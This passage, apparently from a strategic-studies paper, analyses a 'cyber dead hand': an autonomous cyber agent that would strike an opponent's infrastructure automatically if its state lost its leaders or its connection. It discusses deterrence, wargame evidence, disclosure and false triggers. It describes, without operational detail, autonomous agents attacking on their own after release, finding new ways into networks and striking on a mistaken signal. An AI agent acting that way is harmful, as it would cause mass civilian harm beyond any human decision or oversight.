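Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if its state lost its leaders or its connection. This is the one use of autonomy that could, in principle, make a first strike less attractive. In the calculation above, a dead hand that was certain to work would reduce s to zero, because attacking its owner would trigger its release instead of preventing it. The dependent state would then never gain by striking first.

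A dead hand suits a weak state partly because it is cheaper than a nuclear arsenal. The agent could also do great harm to a dependent opponent, while a state with few networks would have little to fear from a cyberattack in return. Its threat would be easier to believe than an ordinary one, because nobody would have to decide to carry it out after the leaders were dead. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and stronger opponents have bombed it twice, so it has a clear use for such an agent.

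Schneider and colleagues found that players chose similar arrangements when they thought an enemy could hack their nuclear command. Some teams gave launch authority to lower-level commanders or to automatic systems. One team planned to have commanders retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and to tell the neighbour about this plan. These teams were as strong as their opponent, so a dead hand probably doesn't appeal only to weak states. Its appeal may depend more on how much leaders fear losing control than on how weak their state is.

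A dead hand can deter the neighbour only if the neighbour knows about it. A neighbour that doesn't know will still think that a first strike has an 80 percent chance of success, and will still attack once it puts the chance of a release above 40 percent. It will then suffer the retaliation anyway, for a total loss of 48 in the example. A secret dead hand might still reassure its owner, who would feel less need to act on a doubtful warning.

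Revealing an autonomous cyber agent may make it useless. If a government proved that its agent was already inside an opponent's power grid, the opponent would search for the agent, remove it and fix the flaw it had used. Booth and Reddie describe this as a general weakness of cyber threats. A vague announcement would reveal less but would be easy to dismiss as a bluff. In a 2018 review of the evidence, Schneider found no evidence from wargames that cyber operations send effective signals, partly because "cheap talk" requires no sacrifice from the speaker.

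The specialists who compared the three routes doubt that more capable agents would resolve this conflict between secrecy and credibility. They are probably right about their example, an agent already hidden in an opponent's infrastructure, but autonomy may weaken the conflict more than they think. An agent that found new ways in after its release would lose less from disclosure. Its owner could demonstrate it on a test network, or release it briefly against an unimportant target, without giving up any particular foothold. Defenders would still learn something about its methods, and a demonstration against a small network would not prove that the agent could black out a country.

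Even a dead hand that everyone believed in would need a reliable trigger, and lost contact with home is a poor one. An agent set to strike after a day of silence could have attacked during North Korea's 32-hour outage in October 2026, or during the 88 days for which Iran's government cut off its own country. A longer delay would reduce false alarms but give defenders more time to find the agent. A hold signal from its owner would help, though an enemy might learn to fake or block it.
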